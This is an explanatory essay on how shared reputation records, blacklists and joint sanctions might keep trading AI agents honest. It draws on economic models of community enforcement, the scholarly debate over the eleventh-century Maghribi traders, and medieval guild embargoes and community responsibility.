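# Reputation records, shared blacklists and joint sanctions for AI agents that trade in open markets

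## How the threat of lost trade keeps a trader honest

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, including payments, for someone. Such agents now buy services from one another over the open internet, often without a person checking each purchase and without either side knowing who is behind the other. Long before computers, many merchants dealt with a similar problem by keeping track of who had cheated, telling one another, and refusing to trade with the offender. Whether this remedy could work for AI agents depends on how it keeps traders honest.

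Suppose a law firm's AI agent has 600 contracts to summarise. It finds another agent, one it has never dealt with, that offers to run each contract through an expensive, well-regarded language model for five cents. They use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The buyer asks for a summary, and the seller's server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The buyer signs a payment and sends the request again. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment, the seller does the work, and the facilitator sends the payment to a blockchain. The seller hands over the summary only after the blockchain has confirmed the payment.

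At that last step the seller has both the money and the summary, and it can keep both. It can also deliver something worse than it sold, by running the contract through a cheap model and charging for the expensive one. Or it can pad the bill. Many model services charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and count tokens of hidden reasoning that the customer never sees; *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) is an attempt to catch that kind of overcharging from outside. (The buyer has its own opening, since the seller does the work before the payment is final.)

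Some resellers already seem to be selling a different AI model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer well-known models without the original companies' regional limits. They tested 24 offerings from three resellers with a fingerprint check, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. A failed check suggests a swap but doesn't prove it. On a set of medical questions, though, one Google model scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% through the resellers. The customers they traced were mostly academic researchers. An AI agent using the same resellers would have had no better protection.

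### Why courts help little

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, put the average x402 payment on one blockchain at 5.5 cents in the month to early August 2026. Most such payments may not be real trade, since Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced about 85% of an earlier batch to self-payments and transfers within clusters of linked accounts. A seller that cheats 100,000 buyers of five cents each makes $5,000, but no buyer loses enough to justify legal action.

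It is also unclear whom to sue. The buyer and seller have no account or earlier contract with each other. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that the person behind an AI agent may live in another country, have no money, or be impossible to find. Srinivasan (2026) adds that lawmakers are writing liability rules for a single agent, while in practice one agent splits a task among agents from other companies.

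Even for human traders, the legal system steps into small online sales only in the most flagrant cases, according to *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the economic theory. Marketplaces rely on ratings instead. In Masten and Prufer's (2014) model, courts and communities tend to support different kinds of transaction, and adding community sanctions protects a wider range of deals than courts could alone. However, *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing economies of AI agents, counts reputation among the tools that fall short when agents are pseudonymous, short-lived or spread over several legal systems.

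### What a cheat stands to lose

A reputation record is stored information about a party's past conduct that others consult before dealing with it. A blacklist is a cruder tool that lists parties its users refuse to deal with. A joint sanction is a penalty, usually refusal to deal, that many parties impose for a wrong done to one of them. Identities that are easy to create threaten all three. Whitewashing means escaping a bad record by returning under a new identity. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, for example to praise itself or discredit a rival. De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés, in *Reputation*, distinguish personal scores, which each trader works out from its own dealings and those of parties it trusts, from global scores, which are the same for everyone. Global scores spread information more widely, but they are hard to protect from Sybil attacks without a central operator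 to check identities.

The threat behind all this comes down to one comparison. Take a seller that earns 2 on each job, after costs, and has one chance to steal 30. It cares about the future, but a little less with every step: it values each next job at 0.95 of the one before. If it stays honest, the jobs still to come are worth this much to it today:

2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38

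If it steals and every customer then refuses to deal with it, it gains 30 and loses 38. It does better to stay honest. In general, a trader stays honest when

G < w × δ / (1 − δ)

where G is the gain from cheating, w is what the trader earns per job, and δ (the discount factor, here 0.95) is the value of the next job relative to this one.

If instead only the victim stops trading with the seller, and that victim supplies a tenth of the jobs, the seller loses 3.8 and keeps the 30. Economists call this bilateral punishment, in which each customer acts only on its own experience. It can work between two firms that trade every day, but it does very little in a market where a seller meets most of its customers once. The case for sharing records is that it can raise the seller's loss from 3.8 to 38.

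In the example, the threat of lost trade deters a theft of 30 only if the seller expects to lose more than about 79% of its future trade, which is worth 38. If the victim notices the theft nine times in ten, and the news reaches customers who provide 85% of the jobs, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.85 × 38, or about 29, and stealing pays. The seller's patience matters as much. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the seller is still in business at the next job. If that chance is nine in ten, future trade is worth only 18. An operator (the person or firm that runs an AI agent and keeps its earnings) who plans to close next month has hardly any future trade to lose. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had already stopped operating by the time the paper was written.

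*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) turns this comparison into a model of AI agents. A good record brings a seller more business, which gives the seller more to lose but also more of other people's money to steal. In the model, the honest fee and the possible theft both grow in proportion to the volume of business, while the direct cost of starting again after misconduct is fixed. A cost that deters a small seller may therefore do little to deter a large one. The paper also examines a stake, which is money the seller deposits in advance and loses if someone establishes misconduct. With a stake of 27 in the example above, losing a single customer would be enough to deter theft, since 27 plus 3.8 is just over 30. But a stake also makes honest selling less profitable, because the seller can't use the deposit elsewhere.

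### Why outsiders would punish

The victim has an obvious reason to avoid a trader who cheats. Other traders have lost nothing, and turning down the cheat's cheap offers would cost them money, so they need a different reason to join the boycott.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gave the classic answer, using a model in which traders keep changing partners. In every meeting, each side chooses whether to deal honestly or cheat. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. If a cheat meets an honest trader, the cheat earns more than 1 and the honest trader makes a loss. In a single meeting, cheating therefore pays better whatever the other side does.

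Kandori showed that honesty can survive here even if traders know only what has happened to them. A trader that has been cheated starts cheating everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the whole community, including the trader that started it. A trader that foresees this, and is patient enough, will not cheat first. The punishment comes from third parties and needs no record, but it harms innocent traders as well as the guilty one.

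It is also fragile. Wolitzky describes later work in which each trader has some small chance of being one that always cheats. In a large enough anonymous community, honest dealing then collapses however patient the other traders are, because one more cheat among many makes almost no difference to what anyone observes. It also collapses when traders can recognise their partners, if any two traders seldom meet. Each meeting reveals one fact about one partner, so by the time a trader has learned enough to watch everybody, punishment comes too late to deter cheating. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip before they deal, telling each other what they think of everyone else. A market with tens of thousands of AI agents will surely contain some that are faulty or malicious, so personal experience alone looks unable to keep agents honest there.

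The important result for records in Kandori's paper is a theorem about visible labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. If each trader has a label that changes by a fixed rule according to its conduct, patient traders can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. Each trader needs to see the label of the partner it has just met, but need not know the history of the whole market.

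The rule for changing labels gives outsiders a reason to punish. In a version that Wolitzky works through, a trader keeps its good label only if it deals honestly with partners whose labels are good and acts against partners whose labels are bad. A trader that treats a known cheat like anyone else loses its own good label and the trade that comes with it. Kandori's rule also needs some forgiveness, because in a community full of bad labels, innocent traders might otherwise lose too much by punishing to be willing to do it.

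If a trader's record shows only its own actions and not its partners', cheating a cheat looks the same as cheating an honest partner, so traders who punish cheats in kind damage their own records. Wolitzky shows that honesty can then break down completely, at least where cheating an honest partner is more tempting than cheating a cheat. Blacklists have an advantage over retaliation in kind because refusing to deal avoids much of this problem. A trader has no wish to refuse a partner it expects to be honest, so others need not work out whether a refusal was justified.

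### Six conditions

In an actual market, labels may be inaccurate and some traders may not see them, though a theorist can assume otherwise. A joint sanction in such a market keeps traders honest only to the extent that six conditions hold.

1. Someone detects the cheating. A missing summary is obvious, but a summary from a cheaper model may not be. Honest sellers also alter a model's answers through settings that they do not publish, and a dishonest one may swap models on only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a statistical test for telling the two apart from the text of the answers.

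2. Traders agree on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast (2010), in *What is Law?*, found in their model that law can coordinate punishment by private parties only if it classifies conduct as wrongful or not without ambiguity. If half the market thinks it fair to substitute a newer and cheaper model, half the market will go on buying.

3. The news travels. It has to reach the cheat's next customers before the cheat does.

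4. Those who punish gain by it, or at least do not lose. A seller that others shun can offer a discount, and every buyer who accepts weakens the sanction.

5. The cheat cannot return under another name. That takes a persistent identity, meaning one that its holder cannot cheaply abandon and replace. A seller that can start afresh at once, on the same terms as before, loses only the price of the new name.

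6. A wrongly accused party can clear itself. The entry of an honest party on a blacklist is a false listing, and a list that everyone uses and nobody can escape takes the full 38 from an honest seller just as it does from a thief.

False listings also weaken deterrence. Suppose that with each honest job, the seller in the example runs a 2% risk of being listed by mistake and never getting off the list. Each future job is then worth 0.931 of the one before instead of 0.95, which lowers the value of an honest seller's future trade to about 27. The theft still brings in 30, so a seller whom an accurate list would have kept honest now does better to steal.

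### What a sanction on an AI agent can hit

When a human merchant cheats, it is fairly clear whom to shun, but a sanction against an AI agent can fall on the running copy of the program, its operator, the underlying model, or the developer that trained the model.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show the danger of punishing the wrong party. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one also fails, and Anna may even confess to what Betty did. Copies of an agent that all earn money for one operator resemble the twins in this second case. Shutting out a single running copy achieves almost nothing, because the operator can stop it and start another.

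The threat of lost trade applies to the operator, because the operator keeps the earnings. But operators can be hard to find. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

Refusing every agent that runs on a given model would shut out many honest operators. It might still make sense when the fault lies in the model itself, for instance if the model tends to invent results when a task is hard, because changing the operator would not fix that. Only the developer can fix such a fault. The developer is a poor target for sanctions over ordinary fraud, because it may have had no part in the sale and a user with bad intentions is more likely to be responsible.

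Arbel and colleagues think that penalties on people will not be enough, because AI agents make many decisions that no person foresees or reviews. They want the law to create an "algorithmic corporation". Identifiable humans would own it, AI agents would run it, and it would hold property that a court could take. They expect the agents to avoid penalties to protect that property. The proposal needs new law, and its prediction about how capable agents would behave is theoretical. A buyer today may see only a payment address, and Ling and colleagues note that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls it.

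## The Maghribi traders of the eleventh century

The Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders, are the standard example in economics of merchants who kept one another honest by sharing news and shunning cheats. Their families came from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt), and in the eleventh century they traded all over the Muslim Mediterranean.

A merchant in Fustat, now Old Cairo, could avoid a long voyage by sending his flax to an overseas agent in Palermo, but he could not watch the sale. If the flax sold for 100 dinars, the agent could report 80 and keep the difference. The agent could also neglect the goods or disappear with them. Prices moved and cargoes spoiled, so a poor return did not by itself prove misconduct. Someone who buys a summary from an unknown AI agent is in a similar position, except that the merchant knew his overseas agent's name, family and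 home town.

Nearly everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. Many business letters ended up there too. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders, most of them letters.

### Greif's coalition

The Stanford economist Avner Greif used these papers to explain how the traders could trust people they could not watch. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argued that the Maghribis formed what he called a coalition. Its members hired only other members as overseas agents, and none of them would hire a man who had cheated another member. If such a man later sent out goods of his own, others could cheat him without being considered cheats. Traders reported one another's conduct in the same letters that carried news of prices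 and ships.

The last rule put a cheat's own capital at risk, and most members had capital to lose. Greif (2012) reports in *The Maghribi traders* that 71% of the traders who appear repeatedly in the letters both sent out their own goods and handled other people's. The figure for Genoa in the mid-twelfth century was 21%.

Members also had to agree on what counted as cheating. A merchant's instructions could not cover every change in the market, so in Greif's account agents also followed a customary merchants' law, an unwritten code of what an honest overseas agent does when his instructions run out. Khalluf ben Musa, a trader in Palermo, sold a partner's pepper early and at a low price because he was afraid of arousing suspicion, and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, though he had no legal duty to do so. Late payment appears often in the documents, but Greif (2008),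 in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, notes that traders attributed it to a shortage of cash and did not treat it as misconduct that called for punishment by the group.

### Why a merchant would refuse a known cheat

A merchant may be tempted to break a rule against hiring cheats, since a cheat who needs work may offer good terms. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses a model to explain why a merchant would keep the rule even if nobody punished him for breaking it. The explanation depends on how much a merchant must pay to keep an overseas agent honest. The example below simplifies the model and uses invented numbers.

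Suppose an overseas agent can steal 100 dinars in a season, and values next season's income at nine tenths of this season's. Even if he is honest, he has a 30% chance each season of losing his job because his merchant goes bankrupt or moves to another route. An honest agent without a merchant has an 80% chance each season of finding a new one, while a known cheat never finds one. An agent earns nothing while he has no merchant.

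A thief gets 100 dinars and then nothing more, so the merchant has to make the job worth at least 100 to the man who holds it. Call the value of the job V. It includes this season's wage, W, and everything the man can expect afterwards if he stays honest. Because he would soon find another merchant, being out of work with a good name is worth nearly as much to him as a job, about 0.976 V. So

V = W + 0.9 × (0.7 V + 0.3 × 0.976 V)

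which makes W a little under 0.11 V. For the job to be worth 100, the wage must be just under 11 dinars.

Now suppose the merchant considers a man who is known to have stolen before. If this job ends, nobody else will take him on, however honest he has been in it. For him, being out of work is worth nothing, and the sum shrinks to

V = W + 0.9 × 0.7 V

The wage is now 0.37 V, or 37 dinars. The cheat costs more than three times as much to keep honest because he has less to lose, so a merchant saves money by turning him away.

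Under Kandori's rule, a trader who treats a known cheat like anyone else loses his own good label. Greif's model has no such punishment for a merchant who hires a cheat, but he has to pay the cheat more than he would pay another agent or be robbed. Everyone in the model, including the cheat, is equally ready to steal when it is profitable.

The deterrent depends on the gap between the two chances of being rehired. If merchants ignored thefts from other people, a thief would also have an 80% chance of finding work next season. He would keep the 100 dinars and be nearly as well off afterwards as an honest man. To outweigh that gain, the job would have to be worth more than 800 dinars, which requires a wage above 87. Merchants would have to pay cheats and honest men the same wage, so none would gain by refusing to hire a cheat. Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, because a merchant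 gains by shunning cheats only if he expects other merchants to shun them too. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected this of each other and the merchants of Genoa did not, and that the Genoese relied more on courts as a result.

The wage in the model stands for whatever the overseas agent gains from the relationship in a season. Most agents who served the Maghribis took no pay. Harvard Law School's *HLS Private Law Workshop* (2017) explains that under a custom called suhba, a merchant who asked another to sell his flax owed him a task of equal value, such as an introduction to important merchants.

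An innocent man whom everybody believes to be a cheat has the same poor prospects as a real cheat, so he also costs 37 dinars. Even a merchant who privately believes he is innocent therefore does better to hire somebody else.

### Four disputes in the letters

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, two economists then at Cambridge, went through Greif's evidence letter by letter in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They found five cases that might show a whole community punishing a cheat, and concluded that none of them did. In four of the five, the conclusion depends heavily on how the evidence is read.

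On 17 March 1055, Abun ben Zedaka wrote from Jerusalem to Hayyim ben Ammar, a trader in Alexandria. People were accusing Abun of taking a Maghribi gentleman's money. He complained that he could not greet anyone without hearing about a debt, and that the rumored sum had grown from 100 dinars to 500 and then to 1,000. Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, and Nahray ben Nissim, the most important Maghribi merchant in Fustat, had stopped answering them.

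Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off dealings with Abun and resumed them only after he compensated the man he had wronged. Edwards and Ogilvie printed the letter in full. In it, Abun does not mention merchants in Sicily or any compensation. Within four years he was doing business with Nahray again. Edwards and Ogilvie also read the letter as evidence that the accusation came up in a court of law. Greif replied in 2012 that the word translated as "court" can mean any hall where people gather. He added that Hayyim had relatives in Sicily who would have heard the story, and he quoted another letter in which Abun complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him, but he did not discuss the compensation again.

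Greif seems to have the stronger argument about the court, and his critics seem to have the stronger one about Sicily. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abun cleared his name but afterwards had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones. If she is right, the accusation continued to hurt his trade after he had answered it.

Samhun ben Da'ud, in the Tunisian city of Qayrawan, asked Joseph ben Awkal, his associate in Fustat, to pay two creditors there. Joseph thought that Samhun had shorted him on their profits, so he neither paid the creditors nor told them of the request. They wrote angry letters about Samhun, who complained to Joseph that "my honor has been disgraced". Edwards and Ogilvie object that the news can be traced to only two cities. Greif replies that those were the two main centres of the trade, and that a merchant need not hear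 about every misdeed as long as he can find out about a man before hiring him. That is a fair answer, and checking a man before hiring him requires much less information from letters than keeping every merchant informed of everything.

Around 1050 Maymun ben Khalfa wrote from Palermo to Nahray, defending a man with whom Nahray was in dispute. He said that the man was not at fault and that the affair worried everyone. Greif originally thought Maymun feared having to join a punishment he considered undeserved. Edwards and Ogilvie think the man was the merchants' official representative in Palermo, so doubts about him would naturally worry them all. Greif answers that Maymun called him a respected elder, not a representative, and that his supposed guilt would make him more expensive for everyone who employed him. That fits Greif's model, but Maymun did not say why people were worried, so his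 one sentence about it is not enough to decide between the readings.

The most complicated case began around 1040. Ya'qub ibn Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yahya ben Musa in Tunisia of withholding money that Yahya and his late father owed him. When a power of attorney for use against Yahya arrived from Egypt, people turned hostile, and those who owed money to his father's estate withheld it. Yahya turned to a judge, who "stopped the affair". Edwards and Ogilvie stress that a legal document set off the boycott and that a judge ended it. Greif stresses that the court never made Yahya pay and that the judge's role was to persuade other traders to relent.

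Both descriptions fit what happened, since the dispute involved both a boycott and a court. The head of the Jewish community in North Africa reassured Yahya that people remembered such things, and that Ya'qub had behaved like this before. Accusers evidently had reputations too, which gives some protection against false accusations. That protection may not have been enough for Yahya, whose name later appears on a list of people receiving charity.

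### Courts, outsiders and slow news

Edwards and Ogilvie also argued in 2008 that the traders relied mainly on the law. They cited Gil's view that business associations were normally based on a deed drawn up by a court, and gave examples of Maghribis going before Jewish and Muslim judges and even the sultan. One Tunisian merchant had a court certify his late partner's letters, in three copies, to prove what the partner had owed him.

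Greif replied that, by his count, about three quarters of the relations between merchants and overseas agents had no legal contract behind them. Of the 745 documents in Gil's main collection, 29 came from courts, and 13 of those dealt with the estates of dead traders, where the law required a court. The Tunisian merchant with his three copies was also pursuing a dead man's debt. Of the 29 court documents, three recorded disputes between a merchant and his overseas agent, and another three may have.

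The courts were also slow. Around 1075 a merchant named Yahuda ben Musa formed a partnership with a man who then avoided him for ten years, sending neither money nor accounts. Yahuda went to court only in 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat. Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments, so a debtor gained by delaying.

Counting cases can mislead, however. Edwards and Ogilvie later suggested that records in Arabic script, which Muslim courts used, were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif replied that many papers in Arabic script did survive there. More fundamentally, as he himself notes, a court that deters cheats may leave behind as few lawsuits as a useless one. Likewise, an effective threat of boycott may leave as few boycotts on record as an ineffective one. Only about 5% of the letters mention any dispute, which could mean that the threat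 of exclusion worked or that the traders were on good terms for some other reason.

The figures on outsiders are firmer. Edwards and Ogilvie gave examples of Maghribis in business with Muslims, including one merchant who, according to the historian Norman Stillman, had a "whole army" of Jewish and Muslim overseas agents. Such dealings would have been too risky if only the threat of exclusion from the group kept people honest. Greif traced all of their references and found six Muslim partners and overseas agents, or ten at most, compared with at least 550 Maghribi partners and agents in the same body of letters, a share of under 2%. In Genoa, between 1155 and 1164, people from outside the city carried or received at least 18% of the money that investors sent abroad through others. Greif's model also predicts a few outsiders. An outsider cannot hope for work from other members, so he must be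 paid more to stay honest, and a merchant will use him only where the extra profit justifies the higher pay.

Slow news is harder to explain away. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to their brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. If news of a death took that long to reach a man's own family, news of a theft might take as long to reach a merchant across the sea, and the thief could keep working there in the meantime.

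Merchants did not always believe what they heard. Khalluf, the pepper seller, wrote to his partner that he would have stayed out of the partnership if he had paid attention to the talk, so he had plainly heard bad reports and ignored them. Edwards and Ogilvie add that if an accused man could end his exclusion by paying compensation, as Greif had said, a dishonest merchant could accuse him falsely to collect the money. Greif's model leaves this out because it allows only overseas agents to cheat. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) reworked the model to reflect more closely how the traders actually punished cheats, and argued that those practices may have been necessary for cooperation when information was poor.

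### What survives the dispute

The two sides ended up closer together than their language suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif lists how the position of his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, changed. In 2008 they called the legal system the main way the Maghribis enforced contracts. In 2009 they put it alongside reputation and repeated dealings between the same two people. In the final version of their article, published in 2012, they accepted that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. They still denied that this network was exclusive or had clear boundaries, and they thought the evidence too thin to say how much the courts had mattered.

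Greif also loosened his position, though he presents it as unchanged. In 1989 he defined the coalition by an understanding that members would hire only other members. In 2012 he wrote that there was no evidence of a collective decision to shun outsiders, and that his main point would hold even if the relevant group was all Arab Jewish traders.

Goldberg, who has worked directly with the letters, does not fully side with either. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) argues that the business community as a group did help to enforce agreements, but in a rather different role from the one Greif had proposed. Goldberg's (2012) book on the Geniza merchants describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms to manage people far away. Her earlier count of what the letters contain, which Greif cites, found that about 15% of the text discusses other traders' behaviour and just over 1% discusses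 legal action of any kind. She also found that the traders wrote much more about whom to choose than about how to stop someone from cheating once hired, which makes their letters look more like job references than a blacklist.

All of this can work without news reaching everybody. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the letters and found that traders were clustered in cities, with a limited number of strong ties between cities. Traders in such a network can pool information locally and pass on what matters with far less effort than telling everyone everything. In her account, the network could have supported long-distance trade with little or no help from public courts, even when some of the news was wrong.

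The strict version of Greif's coalition, in which every member refuses to deal with a man who cheated any one of them, remains unproven. No surviving letter records such a boycott. There is good evidence for a weaker version, in which traders heard about one another's conduct and some withheld trade or payment over wrongs done to other people. Traders also relied on courts, which recorded agreements, made disputes public and sometimes cleared a trader's name. Greif's model still explains, in theory, why a merchant would shun a cheat out of self-interest, provided that merchants can learn of a theft and expect others to care about it.

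It also assumes that a cheat stays recognisable. This was nearly true of the Maghribis. Greif knows of seven cases in which people, Jews or Muslims, fled to another country to escape their obligations, but a trader who did so presumably left behind many of the connections that brought him work. Abun did not hide his identity at the height of his troubles. He asked Hayyim to greet all their Maghribi friends for him, "each one by name", and signed himself "al-Qabisi", after the North African city where he was born.

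## Guild embargoes and expulsion from the diamond trade

Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily began charging Jewish importers a 10% tariff, although Islamic law set the rate at 5%. The Maghribi traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler dropped the extra charge. They seem to have organized the boycott without any formal body to declare it or punish those who ignored it. But every Jewish trader had paid the tariff and so had a grievance. If the ruler had robbed only a few of them, the rest might not have joined a boycott.

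Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds helped to restrain rulers of that kind. They used "guild" to mean any organisation that had power over merchants at home and acted for them abroad. In some Italian and German towns, the guild was virtually the same as the town government.

### Why a ruler could cheat a few merchants safely

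Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later book chapter, sets out the model in full. The following example uses invented numbers that fit the model. Each year 1,000 merchants visit a trading town, and each does 1,000 marks of business. The town takes a tenth of that in tax and spends half of the tax on protecting the merchants. It saves 50 marks for each merchant it taxes but doesn't protect.

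The town already has as many merchants as it can use. If one of them never comes back, the others pick up nearly all his business, and total trade falls from 1,000,000 marks to 999,999. The town's profit falls by a twentieth of a mark a year. If the town values next year's income at nine tenths of this year's, the lost profit is worth 0.45 marks today, while cheating him gains it 50. If nine friends leave with him, trade falls by 100 marks and the lost profit is worth 45 marks today, which is still less than the town gains by cheating him.

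In general, let f(x) be the yearly value of trade with x merchants (here x × (2,000 − x)), t the tax rate, c the cost of protection per mark of trade and δ the discount factor. For each small fraction of the merchants that the town cheats, its net gain is that fraction times

c × f(x) − [δ / (1 − δ)] × (t − c) × x × f′(x)

The second term is the future trade lost when the victims stay away. It depends on f′(x), the trade that one more merchant adds, which is zero when trade is at its most valuable level. At that level, the town can cheat a few merchants and lose almost nothing, however patient it is.

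If all 1,000 merchants leave, the town loses 50,000 marks a year, which has a present value of 450,000 marks. Cheating them all would have saved it only 50,000. A complete embargo is therefore a powerful threat if merchants keep to it.

### How a guild held an embargo together

Merchants are more tempted to break an embargo as others leave. With only 100 merchants left in the town, each does 1,900 marks of business instead of 1,000. The town also has reason to protect each one again, because it would lose about 810 marks in future profit by driving him away and save only 95 by not protecting him. A merchant can work this out, so he goes back, and others follow. With these numbers, the town can win back 941 of the 1,000 merchants, because each man's own threat to leave is enough to make the town protect him. The town has then lost about a third of one per cent of its trade, worth some 1,570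 marks, so it would have gained overall by cheating as few as 32 merchants and accepting the embargo.

In the model, merchants may also all keep to an embargo because they expect the town to rob anyone who breaks it. Greif finds this implausible, since a town short of trade has good reason to welcome merchants who break the embargo.

A guild could enforce an embargo by punishing members who broke it. Many guilds had exclusive privileges at home, such as control of the town's retail trade and freedom from its tolls, and an offender could lose these. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a man of Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could not sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants. Anyone who ignored this ban paid a fine of five shillings.

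Guild officials listened to excuses for breaking an embargo. In 1343 Genoa was embargoing the Persian city of Tabriz, whose ruler had confiscated Genoese goods. A Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China, left his goods with his companions and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because he had been forced to go that way and had carried no merchandise.

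Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), however, reworked the model in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* and concluded that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo.

### The embargo of Bruges, 1358 to 1360

German merchants in Bruges belonged to an office called the Kontor, which had no power over them in their home towns. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, they moved their business to Aardenburg along with most other foreign merchants. Two years later Bruges agreed to new terms and the Germans returned. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif thinks Bruges had realised that the Kontor could not stop other Germans from coming to trade during an embargo.

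The merchants' home towns could punish a town that refused to join an embargo. In 1284 a group of them embargoed Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges for a second time, acting alone. They won, and Bruges kept to the resulting charters for decades.

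The next serious quarrel began around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate German merchants for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. The German towns, by now a league called the Hansa, held their first general assembly in 1356 and put the Kontor under its control. In 1358 they imposed an embargo on Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it.

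Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was not a member of the Hansa, accepted the offer, but the member town of Cologne refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360, and this time the agreement described the merchants' privileges in enough detail "to prevent any one-sided interpretations".

Kampen and Cologne received similar offers, but only Cologne risked expulsion by accepting. That fits Greif's explanation, although Cologne may have had other reasons to stay loyal. The embargo succeeded despite the trade that went through Kampen, so a joint sanction can work without everyone's cooperation if it stops enough of the trade.

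The Hansa later turned its power against competitors. Greif, who admires what the early guilds achieved, writes that the Hansa crushed other groups of traders whether or not they were more efficient. Any group that punishes members by expulsion seems to run this risk, because expulsion frightens members only if they have something outsiders lack, and they will want to keep outsiders from getting it. If von der Fehr and Harbord are right, guilds needed the power to keep people out to sustain trade at its most valuable level.

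Greif defends the early guilds mainly by arguing that rulers encouraged foreign merchants to form them, which they would hardly have done if guilds only took money from rulers. He adds that newcomers could still join, usually for a fee. Sheilagh Ogilvie emphasises the damage that privileges can do. In *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, she concludes that the great fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, flourished when rulers protected everyone's trade and declined when rulers favoured privileged groups.

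### When a whole town answered for one debt

In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told a court in Florence that Ubaldo's heirs owed her money. She asked to collect it from the city of Pisa. Pisa refused to pay, and the court gave her the right to retaliate against the city.

A lender whose foreign borrower did not repay went to the court of his own town. If the court believed him, it seized the goods of any merchants from the borrower's town within its reach and demanded compensation from that town. The borrower's town could either make him pay or lose its trade with the lender's town. Greif (2006), in *History Lessons*, calls this practice the community responsibility system. He gives most of the evidence in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*.

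Suppose a merchant owes 100 florins plus 10 in interest and doesn't pay. The lender spends 5 to complain and his court spends 5 to investigate, so in Greif's model the court demands 120 from the borrower's town. That town spends another 5 on its own investigation and fines the borrower 125, which leaves him 15 worse off than if he had paid the 110 he owed.

The town does this out of self-interest, as long as its future trade and the seized goods are worth more than the bill. A court that cares only about the town's own citizens can still treat the foreign lender fairly, because one citizen's default costs all the others money.

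The lender needed to know only the borrower's name and town, not his past. Merchants from the same town lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts so that these were easy to prove. The threat also worked on a merchant about to retire, who had no future trade of his own to lose, because his town would go on trading.

Under the town charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272), a man whose unpaid debt led to the seizure of a neighbour's goods had to compensate the neighbour. If he refused, the town confiscated his property and expelled him. The practice was also common outside England. Of the 44 commercial treaties that survive from Florence up to 1300, 33 contain rules for it.

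Greif found no sign that towns seized goods from a merchant's fellow townsmen when misconduct was hard to prove, as when an overseas agent had sold goods badly. Even when the dispute was over a simple debt, innocent people suffered. By 1155, students in Bologna had asked for protection from seizure, although they took no part in the loans. When two courts honestly disagreed about a debt, trade between their towns could stop for a while. In Greif's model some of these stoppages are unavoidable, because towns would invent debts if demanding compensation lost them nothing, and would never pay if they faced no retaliation. By the early fourteenth century, Florence had reduced the harm by normally giving foreign merchants a month to leave before seizures began.

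The system worked less well as towns grew and it became harder to tell who belonged to them. In 1275 a court at the fair of St Ives in England held merchants from Leicester liable for Thomas Coventry's debt, though they said he had never been a member of their town. Shortly afterwards Coventry appeared at the fair, said he was from Leicester, and sued his creditors for accusing him falsely. The creditors replied that the court had no power over them because they came from London, which was exempt.

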